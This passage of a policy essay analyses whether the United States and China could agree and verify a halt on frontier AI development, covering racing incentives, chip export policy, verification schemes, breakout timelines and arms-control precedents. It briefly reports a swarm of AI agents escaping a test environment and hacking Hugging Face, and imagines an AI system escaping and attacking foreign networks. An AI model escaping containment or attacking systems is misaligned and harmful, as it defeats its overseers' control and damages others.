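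The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries share in verified safety research, the agreement can last about 25 months. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

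These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, so month 19 is not a reliable date for planning a treaty, but the mechanism is more general. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, and if the number of chips kept growing throughout, cheating would become quicker each year. This favours agreements that also limit chip production, as Abecassis suggested.

### More than two players

All these models treat a country or company as a single player with one set of aims. In practice, a president might favour a pause that the armed forces oppose. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may choose what helps it win, even if another choice would be better for the country. Companies may also want to race when their government or the country as a whole would prefer they didn't, because they keep the profits from racing but share the harm from a catastrophe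 with everyone.

Domestic politics can also favour a moratorium. Voters who fear unemployment or loss of control may support a halt even when officials think the country could win the race. Whether domestic politics favours racing or pausing, an election can change the payoffs, so a rival deciding whether to trust a government also has to consider its successor.

Most of the models have only two countries, so they fit a race for first place better than a worldwide halt. In the RAND example with c = 40, a country needed to be 60 per cent sure that its rival was holding back. If five other countries could each build AGI, the country would need to be about 60 per cent sure that none of them was racing. Even if each had an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five complied would be only 59 per cent.

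## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what each would accept

A government deciding whether restraint is safe has to judge what its rival is doing now. How the United States and China spend money, equip their armed forces and handle advanced chips is better evidence of that than what their leaders say about AI.

### American words and American chips

President Trump talks as if the United States were in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his 2025 Action Plan made dominance in AI the official aim. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy based on the view that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI whose aims do not fully match its users'. The armed forces are adopting the technology, and Central Command, for example, has used Claude through Maven.

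Most of the money for AI in the United States comes from companies. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, expects AI investment to reach as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. That would be around $800 billion. The Pentagon, by comparison, asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in its 2026 budget. The nearest thing to a new Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order comparing the two. It is meant to speed up scientific research using the national laboratories' data and computers, and AGI is not among its stated goals.

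Most of the secrecy also comes from the companies, which withhold the parameters and training methods of their best models, largely for commercial reasons. The government has not publicly imposed the military secrecy that Aschenbrenner wanted.

Chip policy is the hardest part of American conduct to reconcile with a race to AGI. In 2025 the administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then licensed them a few months later. The purpose of licensing them, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, was to keep China dependent on American technology. In January 2026 the administration lifted the ban on the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent charge, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, the Commerce Department had cleared sales to ten of China's top technology firms,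 according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the world's future would not let Nvidia sell its second-best chip to a rival in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. In 2025, the newsletter Transformer made a similar complaint about the H20, accusing Trump of giving up America's long-term advantage for cash. The sales make more sense if the goal is a share of the world market, as the Action Plan described it.

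On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export controls again, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the export rules did not clearly forbid. Data centres that serve customers from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need extra licences. American policy has therefore gone from tightening to loosening and back in under two years, so a Chinese analyst would have trouble finding a plan in it.

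### Chinese words and Chinese chips

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption rather than rank, and gives no date for AGI. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are supposed to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The state's spending also suggests that Beijing worries more about depending on foreign chips than about being first to AGI. A chip fund from 2024 has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, while a national AI fund set up in 2025 has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Local governments and state banks add unknown amounts to both.

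The Chinese army wants AI too. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that drives itself with the help of DeepSeek's models. Such a vehicle could alarm neighbouring states even if it is not a step towards AGI.

The evidence on whether China is racing in secret is mixed. Its leading companies publish many of their best models, which would be odd if China were secretly racing to build superintelligence. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, so Beijing does regard what they know as worth protecting. The state could also run a closed programme alongside the open ones.

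China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is the best evidence that it is not putting the race to AGI ahead of all its other goals. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would probably have bought every H200 it could get. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in the spring that no sales were final and that Chinese policy stood in the way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders" in November, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

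Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, but Lutnick's testimony supports his account. Chinese companies seem keener than their government to get American chips. They rent them in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China.

### The compute gap

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity but is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work.

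The American site is thus about 14 times as large. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that the physical computing behind leading AI grows about 3.75-fold a year, so a 14-fold gap equals about two years of growth. This compares only two sites, and the national gap could be smaller or larger because Chinese companies can spread their work over many smaller data centres or rent computing abroad.

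The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Copying and distillation help to explain why the models are so close, but they would help China less in overtaking the United States than in catching up. The gap could also widen again if progress comes to depend on how many automated researchers a country can run at once.

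China is less likely than the United States to win an open race, which gives it a reason to welcome a moratorium. But an American official who thinks the US advantage in chips will soon turn into a decisive lead has less reason to offer one.

### Is it an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". He argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American narrative, common in Washington and Silicon Valley, and that Beijing's actions do not support it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that many American policymakers assume whoever first gets something resembling AGI wins, and that they built export controls partly on that assumption.

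China's adoption targets and its reluctance to buy H200s support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. So does the Commission's 2024 report, which recommended a crash programme for AGI but found no Chinese one. American companies also stand to gain from the claim that the two countries are racing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would benefit Meta.

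Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so this is weak evidence that the leadership wants AGI. Chinese companies have been clearer about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its goal. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. He was also promising to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

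Ó hÉigeartaigh seems mostly right about the Chinese government and less so about Chinese companies. That difference may not last, because American companies were talking about AGI for years before Washington took it up, and the Chinese state has far more power than Washington does to redirect its companies if it decides superintelligence matters. American talk of a race could also push Beijing into one, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

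### RAND's Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a crisis exercise at RAND about what American officials might do if they thought China had started to sprint toward AGI. The participants acted as senior officials with staffs of their own. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president.

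In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

The participants had the same information but drew different conclusions, depending on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it brought a first-mover advantage wanted the government to respond more aggressively, and so fast that it would have to bypass its usual procedures. The size of the advantage participants expected also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

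They also recognised how little they knew. They would have had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, but Fearon, Winter-Levy and their critics still disagree about that after years of work.

The imagined Chinese programme was about 25 times the size of the real national AI fund, so the exercise is evidence about Americans, not about China. Most worryingly, an intelligence report about a decision was enough to start the argument for a race, with no Chinese AGI or attack in the first turn. Such reports can be wrong, as the American missile estimates of the 1950s were.

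### The call to slow down

The companies themselves started the public argument of autumn 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Over the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the improvement of the best models.

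Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had agreed with him. Altman added that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering. Martin calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. If each would slow down once it had that assurance, their situation is closer to the coordination game. But AI shares fell that week, and a board that expects investors to punish the company for slowing down may prefer to race even if its rival slows down.

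Amodei's proposal also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that he accused of distilling American models. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Trump thought that reining in AI only took a smart president, according to a New York Times report of 14 September that Rendall and colleagues cite. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to be responsible for what they made, but thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

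Commentators in China took the call to slow down as a new form of containment. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, thought American companies wanted a slowdown because Chinese models were improving so fast. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

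The Global Times prints what the party finds useful, so this reflects Beijing's public line but not necessarily its private view. The suspicion is still understandable, because Amodei asked for both restraint and tighter controls on China in the same essay. But it fails as a full explanation, because Coxon had already left Anthropic and had no obvious interest in protecting its lead.

Three more initiatives followed. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits may make development safer, but they don't require a company to slow down.

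Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. His appeal has no force unless the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, take it up.

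### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met twice that autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi does not seem to have agreed. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted them.

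The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would count. The governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to both texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference matters little for a dialogue, but a moratorium would need an exact, shared definition of what it prohibited.

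In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

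Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That is broader than the promise Xi and Joe Biden made in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview and did not say how either side would check it. He also said that competition would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

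An incident channel could prevent a war that nobody wanted. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing took it for a deliberate strike. But the channel would do little to reduce the incentive to race, because each government would fear coming second as much as before. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

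### What each side would need

A deal would have to rest on self-interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made this point before the September summit. It also said there are two races, one between the countries and one among the companies in each. A promise between the presidents would therefore do little unless each could also restrain his own country's companies. Both probably can, but Trump has said he doesn't want to.

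The United States wants to keep its lead and to have proof that China is complying with any agreement, while China wants to avoid being locked into second place. China may also distrust the precedents that Americans like to cite. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) relates that an American columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

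The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib take up the problem of rank in an article of 6 October, Salib (2026), *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second. Whether a deal does so depends on what exactly it limits. Suppose that on some scale of AI ability the United States is at level 30, China is at level 28, and each gains four levels a year, so that China is six months behind. Two years later they would stand as follows:

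| Agreement | United States | China | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 36 | Six months behind |
| Both halve their pace | 34 | 32 | A year behind |
| Both stop at once | 30 | 28 | Two levels behind until the halt ends |
| Both stop at level 32 | 32 | 32 | Equal |

Slowing both countries by the same proportion would double China's lag in time. A shared ceiling slightly above the present American level would remove the lag, so China should much prefer it. An American government that wants to stay ahead would prefer either of the middle rows.

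Goldstein and Salib think the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to bring it to a mutual deal. The obvious things to throttle are China's supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, and its access to rented computing. The threat would work by making the absence of a deal worse for China. If throttling cut China's progress from four levels a year to two, then after two years without a deal it would be at level 32, six levels behind the United States instead of two. Beijing might then accept terms that it would refuse today, particularly if Washington also offered a shared ceiling.

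One objection is that the threat may be too weak. Washington has little leverage from withholding H200s because China is buying so few, and it has already restricted rented chips. It could still offer to lift the restriction on rented chips, and Huawei's low output suggests that further limits on chip-making machines would hurt China. But this kind of pressure weakens over time. Rhodium Group thinks the Biden-era controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and each new round gives Beijing another reason to make itself less vulnerable to the next.

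China could also retaliate. It dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons, and the Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute over their supply. Washington might inadvertently start a trade war in which both countries could do serious damage and would stop discussing AI.

Abecassis's point that threats need assurances applies here too. The United States banned sales of the H20 to China and then allowed them. It also allowed sales of the H200, but then tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that sanctions relief would survive the next scandal or election. Many would also see throttling as confirmation of what Ma suspected.

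If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence, pressure may be the wrong approach. Beijing would give up little by promising not to build it, and might make that promise in return for equal treatment and a secure supply of ordinary chips. Threats could persuade it that superintelligence is worth having. Goldstein and Salib's plan is more useful if Beijing does want superintelligence, or is content to let its companies pursue it while Americans argue about slowing down.

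For now the bigger obstacle is in Washington. The United States can hardly pressure China into a mutual limit that President Trump says he will not allow. It would first have to decide that it could accept a tie with China, and neither he nor Bessent has suggested that it could.

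## Whether a halt could be verified and whether cheating would pay

Even if Washington could accept a tie with China, it would need a way to verify that China had stopped. A government that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped has reason to keep a programme in reserve, and its rival has the same reason. A halt also makes cheating more tempting, because a state that was alone in breaking it would have no competition.

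Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres.

Serious work on verification seems to have barely begun. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on verification tools, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Four months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, found that the methods varied in maturity and still needed more research and testing.

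### Following the chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Scher (2025) estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories made all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record what left each one. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip plants, which are outside this supply chain.

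Chips already sold are harder to trace. MIRI's draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

The chance of detecting a hidden cluster depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to conceal and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult to detect. One reason is that an H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so 10,000 of them use about as much as a town, while 100 use about as much as a large block of flats.

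Satellites, electricity records and customs data already give governments a rough picture of each other's large data centres. An international register and the draft's challenge inspections would be new. In a challenge inspection, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect an unrelated military secret.

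### Checking what the chips compute

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The simplest solution is to turn the chips off. MIRI's draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance, and a person on site can confirm it with today's technology. A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a halt with exemptions, but it would end the ordinary AI services that the exemptions are meant to protect.

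Scher describes two ways to let the chips keep running. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs exchange far more data between groups than finished models do when they answer questions. Or the owner could declare what the chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a small sample of the work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. Research on both methods is at an early stage, and the first would become less useful if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

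Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without revealing them:

1. Hardware in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of all the code and data in use. The other country receives the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The owner later sends the contents, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the contents match the fingerprints, then run the other country's tests on them.
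4. Only the test results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have the security features needed for the first step. The alternative is to install new hardware in line with the network cables. This might take only months to design and install because it doesn't require the most advanced manufacturing, but nobody knows what it would cost at full scale. The neutral data centre doesn't exist yet, and it would have to resist both countries' best hackers. The scheme also covers only data centres that inspectors know about.

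### Guarantees built into the hardware

Hardware could also enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had done or block it from doing forbidden work.

Whoever designed the processor might have hidden a way around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each device could carry two processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself whenever the two disagreed. Doubling the security parts might raise their cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's, which seems a small price for a treaty this important.

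Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if somebody had tampered with 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance if they had tampered with 100. Random testing therefore protects better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

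None of this is ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they saw little progress. Manufacturers would then have to replace or refit the old chips, and refitting might take another year or two. Governments may also dislike the result. MIRI's draft mentions devices that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely, which is close to the foreign button that Putin warned about.

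### Watching the people

Chip inspections cannot detect a few researchers looking for a better algorithm. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on forbidden topics, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The number of people to monitor is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

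The draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise interviews. This is an obvious weakness, because a researcher in a secret state programme is unlikely to confess in front of an official who runs it. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

Whistleblowers might reveal more. The draft would forbid retaliation against them and their families, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them asylum. European Union law already protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. But asylum helps only people who can leave, and Beijing has told some AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret programme would also have fewer potential whistleblowers if AI did more of its research.

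### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

All these checks become harder as better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability. The usual estimate, based on models built between 2012 and 2023, is that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it took the smallest amount of training that had reached that level and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. In the online discussion, the post's author preferred the median because a few unusual models affect it less. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

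*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three older estimates agree on threefold to fourfold. They corroborate each other less than they seem to, because one of them, from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the computing needed to run models rather than train them.

Progress under a cap may also be slower. MIRI's higher figures describe followers, who can copy the leader. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that some discoveries help only very large training runs. It estimates that efficiency at a fixed, very small amount of computing has doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight, with almost all of the gain coming from the invention of the transformer.

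MIRI's draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous model would need 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a developer who stayed within the limit would need methods a thousand times as efficient to build it. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, that thousandfold gain would take log 1,000 ÷ log r years.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
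| 1.9-fold | Forethought, very small training runs | 10.8 |
| 3-fold | Usual estimate | 6.3 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 |

At any of these rates, a halt meant to last decades could not rely on a fixed limit. The research ban is supposed to slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. The treaty could also lower the limit, and MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body do so immediately for 30 days while the council decides. But even at the usual threefold rate, the limit on uninspected clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about half a chip within three years to stay equally safe. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

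Governments could limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare how well their models predict unseen text. This measure, called pretraining loss, reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, which is why a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it a much better measure than computing alone.

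OpenAI's loss figures also suggest that progress can speed up suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to OpenAI fixing old problems with its training and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace may not last, but even a one-off jump would be a problem for inspectors, who might set a limit just before it.

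Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Developers under a loss limit could therefore put their effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI also calculated its loss figures from its own private code, so a foreign government could not check them without something like the neutral data centre.

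### Breakout

A state could break the halt secretly or openly. The next table shows how long training alone would take on hidden chips, using the same hypothetical 10²⁷ FLOP model and MIRI's assumptions about H100 efficiency.

| Hidden H100s | Would others find them? | With today's methods | After a 20-fold improvement | After a 400-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably | 4 months | 6 days | 7 hours |
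| 10,000 | Probably | 3.2 years | 2 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 32 years | 19 months | 1 month |

At first, a secret programme small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter. This safety margin would disappear in about two years if MIRI's forecast rate continued despite the halt, but would last more than five years at a rate of threefold a year. Real projects would take longer than the table suggests because they also need experiments, data and repeated attempts, and a superintelligence might need much more computing than the table assumes.

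An open breakout could be much faster. A country that expelled the inspectors from data centres with a million H100s, or their equivalent, could train the same model in about 12 days. Other countries would know at once, but MIRI's draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which would use up about half of the 12 days.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered shutting down the existing chips and the factories that make them, which would have made this route much slower because a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI and because they think monitoring would be good enough. The draft instead lets the council limit how many chips the world makes each year. If inspectors turn out to be less reliable than MIRI hopes, removing some of the largest clusters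 would be a sensible compromise.

### What others could do to a violator

Under the draft, the council can respond to a violation by demanding closer monitoring, making the violator give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. These measures could work against most countries, since the council controls who gets chips. But the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

Each state would have to rely on its own measures against the other. It could resume development, cut off trade or, as a last resort, attack the forbidden project. The draft requires an attacker to announce publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties agree in advance not to retaliate. A nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might not keep that promise. The threat to resume development is more believable, but it is weak if the violator already has a long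 lead.

Better detection can make up for weak punishment, and the reverse. Take the earlier RAND-based example in which haste cost each country only 10. A country gained 50 by complying, 90 by cheating successfully and 50 if its rival noticed in time, so the threat of a renewed race did not deter it. Suppose now that a country caught cheating also suffers a penalty of P. It should comply if the chance of being caught is greater than

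40 ÷ (40 + P)

If a state gains 40 by cheating successfully rather than complying, deterring it requires an 80 per cent chance of detection when the penalty is 10, 50 per cent when it is 40, and 20 per cent when it is 160. A halt that made sole possession of AGI more valuable would increase the gain from cheating, and both detection and penalties would have to increase to keep the temptation the same.

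A halt weakens the incentive to race if it starts while a violator would still need years to build AGI, inspectors can find any cluster large enough to matter, and violators are penalized before they finish. If it starts late or leaves many chips unaccounted for, the companies that now announce their models would stop developing them, but governments that feared each other would have reason to continue in secret. Secrecy would make that race slower but less careful, because outside researchers could not examine the systems and staff could not discuss accidents.

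Governments might also obey a halt while preparing to resume development. A state could keep its best researchers together on permitted projects and build as many data centres as the rules allowed, so that it could restart quickly if the halt failed. Its rivals could not tell from these preparations alone whether it planned to break the agreement or only feared that others would.

### A pact without trust

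Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that an agreement does not require the two countries to trust each other. Each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Perfect verification is impossible, so an agreement should make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice, which is also what the formula above implies.

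She would also ask the two countries to agree on very little. They will not settle their differences over censorship or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, and on which work to slow or pause if those signs appeared.

This is politically more realistic than a halt lasting decades, because nobody has to stop anything yet. But her restrictions would take effect late. By the time AI was doing much of the research, a violator might be months from a dangerous system, and inspectors would have little time to catch it. A foreign government would also need access to a company's internal records to see most of these warning signs.

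That access is what military powers are least likely to give. A state that reveals enough to prove its compliance also reveals things that make it less safe, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might learn which targets an army is using AI to study. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access, verification and security will complicate even the US-China safety talks, which are far less ambitious than a treaty with inspectors.

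MIRI's draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are more likely to accept these inspections, but their data centres are also the most natural place for a government to put a secret AGI programme. If an agreement left those data centres out, it could verify that companies were complying, but neither government would know whether the other was.

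Harack and colleagues' scheme could narrow this gap by letting test results leave a military site while the data stayed secret. They also suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. Both countries' security services would have to believe that the neutral data centre did not leak and that the other side's test was not a disguised search for secrets. They may never be that confident about systems that control weapons, but they might become confident enough about large training runs, which need less secrecy, if armed forces kept the two in separate buildings.

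## What past arms agreements did to the incentive to race

Rival governments have agreed to limit some of their weapons, even though their armed forces disliked inspectors. Some agreements made a weapon less attractive, while others only pushed the work into secrecy or into areas the agreement didn't cover. The closest precedents for an AI moratorium come from the Cold War, and most of them concern nuclear weapons.

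### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment).

Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would run every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. But the United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage, while the Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources in the first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could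 collect the information and then abandon the process, losing little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

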